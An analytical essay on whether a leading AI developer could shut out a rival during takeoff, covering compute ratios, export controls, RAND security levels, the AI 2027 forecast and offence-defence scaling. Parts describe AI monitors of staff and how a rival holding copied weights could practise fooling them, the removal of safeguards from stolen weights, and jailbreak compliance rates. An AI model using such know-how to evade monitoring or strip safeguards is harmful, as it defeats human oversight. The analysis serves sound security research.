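The best documented gain is the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks when the fixes were public but had not yet reached users. The model produced attacks for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, and victims needed to click only once. At that price, a state could produce a hundred attacks for $100,000, however many chips its opponent owned. More compute lets an attacker search more software, so the leader could still find more flaws in total, but an attacker may need only one that works.

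A rival can download GLM-5.3 for free, but it would gain more from the weights of stronger closed models. CAISI, an American government centre that tests AI models, judged the previous version, GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open model for cyberattacks at release, but well below the best closed American models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to its Mythos Preview model. It says that with the model's help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A rival that had stolen the model could have looked for the same bugs before the developers fixed them.

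For this kind of harm, the copying delay matters more than the compute ratio. Defenders who get a new model first can repair flaws until the rival has a comparable one. AISI's comparison implies a head start of four to seven months over open models, down from six to ten months in its earlier tests. Theft could reduce the head start to weeks. Repairs also have to reach users, and many organisations install updates late.

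Help with weapons may need even less compute, since a few long conversations with an expert model could run on one server. In the 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had ample money for biological weapons but grew a vaccine strain of anthrax that is harmless to people. Good advice might have corrected the mistake. A major state already has weapons scientists, so a stolen model would probably add less to its programme than to a terrorist group's.

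The larger danger is that the model spreads beyond the rival, which might publish it, sell it or lose it to another thief. Anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards, and some released models have weak safeguards to begin with. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which a version of DeepSeek-R1 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common method of evading safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models able to run on consumer hardware match the leading models of a year or less before. At that pace, even a group that could not run the stolen model might be able to run an equally capable one on a home computer within a year.

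## Measure the leader's advantage in compute

Apart from these low-compute harms, what a rival can do with stolen models and methods depends on how many chips it has. The compute ratio, *k*, is the leading project's research compute divided by that of the rival's best project. Research compute means the chips that run experiments, train new models and run AI researchers. It excludes chips that serve customers or belong to anyone outside the project. Most published figures compare countries instead, because national totals are easier to estimate.

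### How a national advantage shrinks

Suppose the leader's country has 10 million chips and the rival's has 1 million. Four companies in the leader's country hold 2 million each, and other businesses use the rest. Each company needs half its chips to serve customers, so it has 1 million left for research. The rival's government puts all its country's chips into one project, which also uses half of them to serve customers and has 500,000 left for research. The leader's country has 10 times as many chips as the rival's, but each of its companies has only twice as many for research as the rival's project. If the rival stopped serving customers, its project would have as many research chips as each company.

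The leader's country could pool its chips too. If the four companies merged and stopped serving customers, they would have 8 million chips for research, against at most 1 million for the rival. But customers' fees help pay for the chips, and competing companies do not merge quickly. An analyst should calculate *k* for both the present arrangement and the best one the leader's country could reach in time.

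Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American AI developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents (one is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022). OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are very uncertain, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

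The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Google alone owned around 5 million, or a quarter of the world's total, so the five used less than a third of all AI compute. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, which left roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for research.

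China's total was not much larger than OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. That implies a total of around 2 million, apparently excluding chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. If China had pooled all of this compute and used half for research, it would have had slightly more research compute than OpenAI. If the five American developers had merged and also used half their chips for research, they would have had about three times as much as the Chinese project.

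China has not pooled its chips, and its developers compete as American ones do. No good public estimate exists of any single Chinese developer's compute. If the largest had a fifth of the national total and used half of that for research, OpenAI's advantage over it would have been a little over 4 to 1. The fifth is a guess, but the example shows how far *k* can fall below the national ratio even when neither country pools its chips.

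### The newest national estimates

As of October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips, a ratio of about 7 to 1. The American share of each year's supply is growing. It was 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that reports the same data.

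Other estimates are higher. Jordan Schneider, editor of the newsletter ChinaTalk, gave a ratio of 10 or 12 to 1 in a summer 2026 CFR podcast, *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, but he was comparing China with the rest of the world. The 80,000 Hours figure of 16 to 1 matches one that the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, uses for training compute, according to Heffernan (2026) in *United States vs China*.

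These sources count different things. Epoch AI works from customs records, so a chip in Malaysia counts as Malaysian even if a Chinese company rents it. There are also no published sales figures for smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* claims only that its total is right to within an order of magnitude. A range is therefore better than a single figure, and 7 to 16 is a reasonable range for the ratio between the two countries' compute.

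The gap between single datacentres is similar. According to Epoch AI in November 2026, the world's largest AI datacentre is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's datacentre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses its own Ascend chips, has about 7% of that capacity. However, SpaceXAI probably ranked fifth among American developers in total compute, and SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. A single large site helps with the largest training runs, but a developer can spread experiments and copies of AI researchers over many smaller sites.

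### Export controls and rented chips

The United States bans the export of Nvidia's best chips, the Blackwell series, to China. It allows sales of the older, weaker H200, but China has in effect blocked imports to make its companies buy Chinese chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Many H200s reportedly sit in Hong Kong, so the Chinese government could ease a shortage by letting them in.

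Until late 2026, a Chinese company could avoid the ban legally by renting Blackwell chips in another country. A New York Times investigation, published in The Indian Express as *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips*, traced at least $5.6 billion of technology that one Chinese-owned supplier in California sent to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. The buyers included datacentres that serve Alibaba and ByteDance.

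In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that runs export controls, issued a rule requiring exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to any foreign datacentre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power (BIS, 2026). The limit equals about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026), which is less than a two-thousandth of what OpenAI had. Datacentres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

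The effect on the ratio depends on how much compute China was renting, and estimates differ. IFP puts rented compute at nearly a quarter of China's supply, while ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* puts it at two-fifths. If the national ratio is 10 to 1 with rented chips included, losing all of them would raise it to about 13 to 1 using IFP's estimate, or 17 to 1 using ChinaTalk's.

China will probably not lose all of its rented compute. The rule doesn't cover datacentres inside the United States, so Chinese companies could rent from those instead. Carnegie Endowment (2026) had pointed out in May that BIS has few powers over such rentals, because a sale to a company operating in the United States is not an export. It suggested that Washington might have tolerated foreign rentals on purpose, to watch what Chinese companies do and to have something it could withdraw later. A leader heading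 into takeoff would have good reason to withdraw access, and American datacentre owners could switch off the chips they rent out, which they couldn't do with chips in China.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents has a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so the low end would be right only if they had covered almost every smuggled chip. Trade records also suggest smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

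Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* attributes to Epoch AI a later, even higher estimate of about two million advanced chips over the same two years. If each were as powerful as an H100, China's total at the end of 2025 would have been over 3 million H100-equivalents rather than 2 million, and every ratio above would fall by about two-fifths.

Fernholz also describes an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, who found signs in the published weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 that the companies had trained them on Blackwell chips. This is good evidence that Chinese developers can use the best American hardware. It does not show that anyone smuggled the chips, which could have been in a rented datacentre abroad.

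The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has an American parent company. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it had deployed technology to track its chips. Both measures should slow new smuggling, but they do little about the chips already in China.

### Chinese production

China's own factories are far behind. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei produces about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each is weaker. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an IFP estimate that American companies will produce 43 to 111 times as much AI computing power as Huawei in 2026.

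Memory and chipmaking tools are the main obstacles. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making a type of high-speed memory that South Korean firms first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's processors, cannot make the most advanced designs and is expanding slowly. The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. That would free China from American suppliers, but the country could still have far fewer and weaker chips.

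New production matters a great deal because total compute grows so fast. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, so about three-quarters of what it had at the end of each year was less than a year old. If the leader starts with seven times the rival's compute and quadruples it while the rival only doubles its own, the leader will have 14 times as much a year later. Strict controls could therefore improve the leader's position considerably within a year or two, even if every smuggled chip stays in China. Once a short takeoff has begun, though, new deliveries will come too late to change much, and the leader will have to rely on the advantage it already has.

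### How compute becomes research speed

During takeoff, a leader with five times the chips can run five times as many AI researchers and experiments, but it will not necessarily make discoveries five times as fast. Many copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas, so some of their work is duplicated. Some experiments cannot start until others finish, and a training run that takes two months delays everyone who needs the result. Economists usually describe such diminishing returns with an exponent, λ (lambda). If research speed is proportional to compute raised to the power λ, a leader with *k* times the rival's compute works *k*^λ times as fast.

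| Compute ratio (*k*) | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 5 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 10 |

If *k* is 5, the leader is five times as fast as the rival when λ is 1 but only about 2.2 times as fast when λ is 0.5. With λ at 0.5, the leader would need 25 times the rival's compute to be five times as fast. Uncertainty about λ can therefore matter as much as uncertainty about the chips.

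No developer has yet handed all its research to AI, so any value of λ for takeoff is an assumption. Human-led research provides weak evidence. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, though its research compute grew somewhat less. Algorithmic progress across the industry did not speed up anywhere near 17-fold, which suggests that λ is well below 1 when human researchers direct the work.

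That comparison probably underestimates λ during takeoff. OpenAI's extra chips let it run more experiments, but it did not gain researchers in proportion, whereas during takeoff chips would supply both. Improvements may also have become harder to find as the easy ones ran out. That would slow both the leader and the rival when each reached the same point, so it would not reduce the leader's relative speed.

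### Whether experiments or researchers are scarcer

Anthropic describes experiments as the main constraint on algorithmic progress. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments rather than final training runs, which fits this view. The finding shows that OpenAI thought experiments were worth the money, but not how much more progress it would have made by doubling the compute it used for them.

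In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner describes a theft just before takeoff, a scenario that puts more weight on labour. It is most plausible if a lagging country mainly lacks skilled researchers. If experiments are the constraint, the stolen AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips.

This dispute matters more to the rival's choice of method than to the compute ratio. AI researchers and experiments both run on chips, so a leader with five times the compute can have five times as much of whichever is scarcer. Duplication and waiting lower λ, and either could occur in both kinds of work. The rival's choice of method depends on whether careful thought can replace large experiments. If it can, a rival with few chips can concentrate on ideas that take little compute to test. If important results appear only at large scale, the rival may be unable to test some of the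 leader's ideas at all, and the leader's real advantage would be greater than the formula implies.

The present gap between American and Chinese models does not settle the value of λ either. Heffernan reports an IFP analysis in which a 16-fold advantage in training compute would give a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and roughly half that with it. But if chips and algorithms together improve the leader's training about fifteenfold a year, a rival with the same algorithms and a sixteenth of the compute will be about a year behind, even if the leader does research no faster. The 13 months could therefore come entirely from bigger training runs, so they are weak evidence of how quickly either side would make discoveries after the leader had shut the rival out.

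### Whether compute or secrets will matter more

Schneider argues that compute will decide the contest in the long run, because countries can match each other on everything else. They can steal weights, copy methods and pay people to label data, and both sides have good scientists. His claim is mainly about how much AI a whole economy can use over a decade, so it only indirectly supports the case that a leader could win a race that might last a year. Anthropic makes the stronger claim that a compute advantage compounds into an algorithmic one, and it thinks closing the loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

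Complaints from Chinese companies also suggest that they lack computing power. Tencent's president told analysts that the new restrictions would slow the training of its Hunyuan models, and the head of Alibaba said its shortage of computing power could worsen over the next two years. Executives who want access to more chips have some reason to exaggerate, but these two were explaining bad news to investors and so also had reason not to overstate it.

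Aschenbrenner took the other side in 2024, placing a high value on secret algorithms. He expected developers to run out of useful training data, and then to need new methods to produce better models, even with a huge cluster. He also noted that the United States was sacrificing a lot for export controls that raised China's compute costs perhaps threefold, while letting secrets leak that were worth about as much. DeepSeek's success with relatively few chips is the usual example in his favour, though DeepSeek also had access to published research and to American models.

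These positions conflict less for a watched leader, which has already lost the advantage of its secrets. Its lead then depends on who finds the next algorithms. If discoveries come mostly from running many experiments, λ is high and the leader's extra chips should put it ahead. If they come from a handful of insights that a small team could have, λ is low, and even a tenfold compute advantage might make the leader only two or three times as fast. Since the evidence cannot yet rule out either, an analyst should test the argument with λ at both 0.5 and 1, and place little trust in a recovery that works only at 1.

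## Estimate how long it takes to shut the rival out

The leader's extra compute will produce a lead only after the rival stops getting the leader's weights and research results. How soon that happens depends on how well the leader protected itself before takeoff and how much of the remaining security work AI can speed up. An analyst should estimate separately when the rival will lose access to the weights and when it will lose access to the research results.

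### RAND's five security levels

To study how to protect model weights, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and defined a security level to match each class.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
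| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disloyal staff | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading intelligence agencies on routine operations | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The leading cyber powers can run over 100 SL4-class operations a year, but they give top priority to only a handful. A developer whose AI has begun to automate research should expect to be the target of one of that handful. Thiergart and colleagues name this situation as a primary use for SL5.

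At SL5, the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is serving customers. Nobody enters the room where the weights are stored without supervision, and hardware comes only from the developer or an extremely reliable supplier. The developer needs eight independent layers of defence, compared with four at SL4 and two at SL3.

RAND's experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. RAND claims only that an SL5 system could plausibly stop most such operations, so a developer that has met every SL5 requirement cannot be sure it has shut the rival out.

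In 2024 RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. Its researchers have since become more optimistic about datacentres that only run finished models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 sites of this kind that developers could build today with proven technology, such as one-way data links, but the sites would have limited connectivity and fixed software. Copies of an AI researcher could run at such a site during takeoff, but the leader would also have to train new models and keep changing its software, so it could not do all its research there.

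### What SL5 would change

The SL5 Task Force, which wrote the draft SL5 standard, is a non-profit project that began in March 2025. About 100 specialists from AI developers, government and datacentre companies take part in its technical work.

Under the draft, a developer does its most sensitive work on an isolated network. A smaller area within that network, called a weight enclave, holds the models and runs only tested and cryptographically signed code. Researchers cannot write and run code inside the enclave. Experiments that an AI model designs run on confined machines elsewhere in the network.

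This arrangement could reduce the leader's advantage in compute. Each enclave has to fit on one site, and any transfer too large for its slow outgoing connection must travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues warn that training one model across several sites may be infeasible. A leader with chips in ten datacentres could still run AI researchers at all ten, but its largest training run might have to fit in one.

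The draft also requires chips that protect a model even when an attacker controls the computer around them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on that computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs do not protect against physical attacks. New security features take years to develop, and developers have to ask for them while the manufacturer is still designing the chip. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that running only programs verified not to leak data, alone or in combination, might avoid this problem. AI might verify programs quickly.

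The task force wants developers to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to switch to SL5 within six months. Its first draft focuses on buildings, hardware and organisational changes, which developers have to plan years ahead.

### Where AI companies stand

Companies do not publish their security levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought the most advanced might have started on SL4, while some were much further behind. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 in late 2024 and Google possibly at SL3. It assumed that around 1,000 employees at such a company worked with the weights every day, which made disloyal staff hard to stop.

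Brundage wrote in 2025 that some AI developers admitted they could not yet keep out sophisticated state attackers, and that others did not aim to.

These accounts are well over a year old, and companies have probably improved since. Official guidance is still at an early stage. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, found that no security standard existed specifically for AI datacentres. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026) examined the gaps in existing standards' protection against state attackers and insiders.

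In July, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) set out draft recommendations for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency. Companies don't have to follow them, according to the legal briefing *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The programme for a NIST workshop that month (NIST, 2026) listed one talk on a RAND standard for SL3 and another on the task force's work, so specialists were apparently still working out what SL3 should mean for an AI datacentre.

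According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5 if they continue on their present path. An analyst could reasonably assume that a leading developer will be at about SL3 when takeoff begins, and then test SL2 and SL4 as alternatives.

### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a scenario in which an American company, OpenBrain, automates its own research during 2027 while a Chinese competitor, DeepCent, tries to keep up. Dean's supplement explains the scenario's security assumptions and is the most detailed public forecast of how long a leader would remain exposed.

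Dean gives each company separate levels for its weights and for its algorithmic secrets, meaning its most useful research results. To reach a level for weights, a company must have a 95% chance of stopping the matching attacker from stealing its best model in under two months. For secrets, it must have a 95% chance of losing no more than one kilobyte of the ten most useful kilobytes of information (a few pages of text) from the past month.

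OpenBrain reaches level 3 for weights in 2026, mainly by restricting fast connections out of its datacentres. China still steals its most advanced model in early 2027. The American government finds out within a month and helps the company improve its defences. Getting from level 3 to level 5 for weights takes about 12 months, even with superhuman AI and top priority from the government.

Secrets take longer to secure than weights. OpenBrain cuts the number of people with access to its latest secrets from about 2,000 to 200 and then to around 100, but one spy remains until August 2027. The company secures its secrets only in 2028, after another three to six months of work that relies heavily on AI for surveillance. If work on securing weights and secrets starts at the same time, the rival can read the leader's research for about 15 to 18 months.

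Dean writes that stealing secrets takes about a millionth as much data as stealing weights, but the accompanying figures, one kilobyte and two terabytes a month, differ by a factor of two billion. With either ratio, a limit on outgoing data that still lets people work will not protect secrets.

The number of people with access matters a great deal because any of them could be a spy. In the forecast, Dean starts by assuming that 0.5% of them are leaking secrets, roughly the rate among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. If each person is equally likely to be a spy, the chance that a team of *n* people contains none is 0.995^*n*. That is under 1% for 1,000 people, 37% for 200 and 61% for 100. To be 95% sure of having no spies, the leader would have to cut the team to ten people or make spies far rarer than one in 200.

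Some of the evidence for these dates comes from anonymous polls at security workshops. Participants largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. They also tended to think that reaching SL5 would take more than six months even if the government gave it top priority. These opinions are informed, but nobody has measured how long reaching SL5 takes.

Most of the forecast's dates are still in the future, but one prediction has already failed. Dean expected China to begin merging its AI companies into a national project around mid-2026, and the companies still compete. That affects the forecast for China's own security more than the 12-month estimate for an American leader. The 12-month estimate assumes a start from level 3, so a leader at level 2 should allow more time.

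### Limits on outgoing data

After the theft in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain closes many of the fast connections out of its datacentres. Its next model is about ten terabytes and would take over three months to steal, which implies a connection of about ten megabits a second.

According to Brundage, an output limit need not stop people working, because almost nobody who uses a model, even among researchers, needs the weights themselves. A connection can therefore be fast enough for questions and answers but too slow to copy the weights. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some called them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would severely disrupt legitimate work and fail to stop theft. Output limits probably suit an unreleased model best, because a company with millions of customers has to send out a great deal of text.

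A researcher who had commented on *AI 2027* before its release later became less confident in these limits, because developers were moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and thieves might compress the weights more than the scenario assumed. At ten megabits a second, a one-terabyte file takes about nine days to steal, and a 100-gigabyte file takes less than one. To make stealing the smaller file take a year, the leader would have to cut the connection to about 25 kilobits a second, which is slower than a dial-up modem.

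A rival that already has an earlier model may not even need to steal the new weights, because it could distil the new model into the earlier one. The same researcher guessed that China would have again stolen the results of OpenBrain's later training, and probably the full weights too, but still found it plausible that OpenBrain would reach SL5 by December 2027.

Slowing the thief can help even if it never shuts the rival out. *AI 2027* describes only three main models before strong security arrives. If each theft takes months, the rival might get one or two of them, and each would be out of date when it arrived. An analyst should count slower theft as a longer copying delay, not as the end of the exposure period.

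### Using AI to watch staff and do sensitive work

Many people expect AI to improve security by finding and fixing software flaws. Buck Shlegeris makes a different case in Redwood Research's *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*. A leader in takeoff will by definition have powerful AI, he argues, and could therefore afford precautions that need too much labour today. He concentrates on insiders because most outside attackers first have to gain the access of an employee. He suggests four uses:

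- An AI reads every command an employee types. It blocks the most suspicious ones and sends doubtful ones to another person for review.
- An AI does sensitive jobs in the employee's place. An administrator asks for a change in plain English and never types the command, which leaves less room to hide something harmful in it.
- An AI writes detailed permissions, so that people and programs can do only what their work requires. Software for this already exists, but few organisations outside the military use it because it is so tedious to set up.
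- An AI investigates suspicious activity that a human team would have no time to look into.

Shlegeris is very unsure whether all this would radically reduce the risk overall. He is more confident that it could stop insiders from taking large amounts of data. It would therefore protect weights better than research results, which can leak in conversation.

He also assumes that the AI is loyal, and he worries that a spy could trick it. He answers that spies get little practice, because the company can catch and dismiss a spy after the first attempt, even if the hundredth would have succeeded. This defence is much weaker if the rival has copied the leader's weights, because the rival's experts can practise on the same monitoring model as often as they like. The leader would need a monitor that the rival has never obtained. The leader could also prevent the investigating AI from seeing any text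 the suspect wrote, which Shlegeris thinks would work for some tasks.

### Protecting weights and conceding many secrets

Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would cost too much, and thinks developers should focus on protecting weights. He compares weights to the private keys that secure internet traffic. Owners routinely keep these keys safe, even though some would be worth billions of dollars to a thief and billions of people use the systems that depend on them.

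In his plan, weights leave a datacentre only if several people approve the transfer. Equipment at both ends of every cable lets through only certain kinds of data, and expert teams repeatedly try to break in. Governments and companies would share the cost of developing the technology. He worries about the burden of security measures because the leading companies are only months apart, and one that lost half its research speed to them would soon fall behind.

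This would be a worthwhile first step for a leader trying to recover, but it would not be enough, because the leader's new research would keep helping both sides. Brundage replies that secrets are valuable only to those with the hardware to use them, and that having the best weights is what counts in the end. His reply is strongest when the leader has far more compute than the rival, and when new methods work only in very large training runs.

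### Why it could take years

The AI safety researcher who argued in 2025 that sabotage may be easier than theft also doubted that developers could stop theft soon, and thought they were at least several years from even a reduced version of SL5. Some of the equipment this required did not exist yet. Developers also depend on a vast amount of outside software, much of it written by individuals. Replacing it with their own would introduce new flaws, because software that few people have used tends to contain more undiscovered mistakes. The researcher expected AI to help find these mistakes but thought new internal tools would remain riskier than popular public ones for at least a couple of years.

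The researcher also expected strict security to slow research, because staff would have to wait for permission to run experiments and would have trouble taking data out. Safety research could slow the most, since much of it involves trying things on the newest model, which few people would be allowed to use. A leader that wanted time for safety work would therefore get less of that work done in the time it gained.

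The slowdown also reduces the value of extra compute. If the leader has ten times the rival's compute and λ is 0.5, it does research about 3.2 times as fast as the rival. A 30% slowdown would cut that to 2.2 times. The loss might be smaller once AI does most of the research, because AI researchers can run inside the isolated network. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an AI assistant with broad access may reveal one team's secrets to another, so the leader would also have to limit what information each AI system can access.

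### Which work AI can speed up

The optimists and pessimists disagree partly because they are talking about different jobs. AI can do some of these jobs almost unaided, while others depend on builders, factories or people's memories.

| Work | What limits the speed | Help from more compute |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing and repairing code | Skilled labour | Large |
| Rewriting outside software | Skilled labour, then testing in use | Large at first |
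| Monitoring staff and investigating alerts | Skilled labour | Large, if the AI is trustworthy |
| Cutting connections and staff access | Managers' willingness | Little needed |
| Vetting staff | Interviews, references and records | Small |
| Constructing secure buildings | Builders, materials and inspections | Small |
| Getting more secure chips | Design, manufacture and delivery | Small |
| Removing an intruder already inside | Finding every way back in | Small |

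Much of this work can go on at the same time, so the slowest essential job determines the finish date. Suppose people would need 24 months for the software and 18 for the buildings without AI. If AI makes the software work ten times as fast and construction 20% faster, the software will take under three months and the buildings 15. Doubling the speed of the software work again would not bring the finish date forward.

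More compute can still help indirectly. If AI takes over most of the research, the leader has fewer people to vet, which is how OpenBrain manages with around 100 people. A leader with many chips can also leave the ones in its least secure buildings unused. If it has ten times the rival's compute and moves its research into sites that hold half its chips, it still has five times as much as the rival.

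An intruder who is already inside is especially hard to remove. According to RAND, most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. The intruder may have stolen passwords, altered a machine's basic software and recruited an employee. Closing one of these routes alerts the intruder, who can then rely on the others. AI can search records much faster than people can, but the intruder may have changed the records.

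A rival that can read the leader's security plans knows which route the leader will close next, so the leader would do better to plan on paper or on machines the rival has never reached, and then close every known route at once. It might be quicker to abandon the old network than to clean it. The leader could build a small new network with fresh hardware and a few trusted people, check its research for sabotage, and then move it across.

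### From preparation to a date

The published estimates differ mostly in how much preparation they assume the leader has done. A leader that already has secure buildings, suitable chips and vetted staff might secure its weights in three to six months, the range the Institute for Security and Technology gives as the task force's aim. Adding Dean's further three to six months for secrets brings the total for research results to six to 12 months.

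A leader that starts at SL3 with full government support and very capable AI might need about a year to secure its weights and 15 to 18 months to secure its research results. Without that much help from AI, a better guess for weights is two to three years. Research results would take longer, and the leader might never fully secure them. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to make SL5 available, covering hardware, software, staff and buildings. The version on IFP's website gives an estimate of two to three years for the necessary coordination across government.

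All these figures assume that the rival's AI does not find new ways in faster than the leader can close the old ones. Even with that assumption, the times are long compared with a fast takeoff. If takeoff lasted a year, a leader that began at SL3 would not secure its research results until after takeoff had ended. Work done before takeoff, especially on buildings and chips, therefore probably affects when the rival is shut out more than extra compute during takeoff does.

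### How the leader would know

A lack of reported attacks does not prove that the rival has gone. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

RAND's SL3 measures include frequent searches for signs of a break-in and comparisons between each machine and a clean reference copy. They also include honeypots, which are fake targets that no honest employee has a reason to open. Honeypots are useless against a rival that has read the plan for placing them. At SL4, the developer's own testers try to steal the weights. If they fail, that is encouraging, but a rival could still succeed with a method they didn't think of.

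Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add canary traps at their second-highest security level for research results. The leader plants false information, for example by giving each team a slightly different version of an invented result. If one version turns up in the rival's work, the leader knows which team is leaking. But the leader must see the rival's work, which usually requires spies of its own. Compulsory holidays and job rotation can also expose irregularities that a disloyal employee normally covers up. Even with these measures, the RAND team considers planted employees difficult to detect.

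A leader can use the results of its searches to estimate the probability that the rival still has access. Suppose it thinks that probability is 50%, and that a search would find an intruder 60% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to about 29%. If a second, equally good and independent search also finds nothing, it falls to about 14%. But if the rival has learned how to hide from both searches, the second adds almost no information.

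The rival's behaviour also provides some evidence of whether it has been shut out. After it loses access, its new models should stop using the leader's latest methods, but this sign may come late because methods it stole earlier can take months to appear in a finished model. A sudden increase in bribery and attempted break-ins would be a quicker sign that it had lost a source, though perhaps only one of several. The best evidence would come from an agent inside the rival's project who could report whether the leader's results were still arriving.

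## Judge whether attack or defence gains more from the same AI

Estimates of when the leader can shut the rival out assume that the leader closes old ways in faster than the rival's AI finds new ones. Whether that is true depends on the offence-defence balance. Most writing about AI and this balance deals with criminals or states attacking ordinary organisations. The watched leader's case is unusual because both sides run nearly the same model, the leader runs more copies, and the rival can read the leader's defensive work as it happens.

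### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

The balance between attack and defence can change as both sides spend more. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, people often describe the balance as a fixed ratio of 3 to 1, but $6 million may not beat $2 million. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows why, using simple models of ground invasions and of the search for software flaws. In both models, extra spending by both sides helped the attacker at first and the defender later.

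They compare this to a border wall. A wall along half a border does little, because attackers can go around it. Doubling the spending closes the gap, so the second half of the wall is worth far more than the first. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap when it invaded.

In software, an attacker can use a flaw only until the defender finds and fixes it. When neither side searches much, each finds a few flaws, mostly different ones, so nearly all the flaws the attacker finds are usable. As both sides search harder, the attacker at first has more usable flaws, but eventually the defender has found almost every flaw, and most of those the attacker finds no longer work.

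This happens only if the defender can cover every point of attack and covering a point stops attacks there. Missile defence probably doesn't qualify, because interceptors would get in each other's way long before they could block every path. If each interceptor stops its target 80% of the time, an average of two missiles get through when 10 meet 10 interceptors, and 20 get through when 100 meet 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe left phishing and other ways of deceiving staff for later work. Defending against those attacks may be more like missile defence than fixing software flaws, since no update makes a person impossible to fool.

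### An example with 200 flaws

Suppose the leader's systems contain 200 flaws that nobody has found yet. The rival finds each one with probability *q*, and the leader finds and fixes each one in time with probability *p*. If the two searches are independent, the rival can expect 200·*q*·(1 − *p*) usable flaws. This is Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model with each side's effort turned into a probability.

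| Rival finds (*q*) | Leader fixes (*p*) | Flaws the rival can use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
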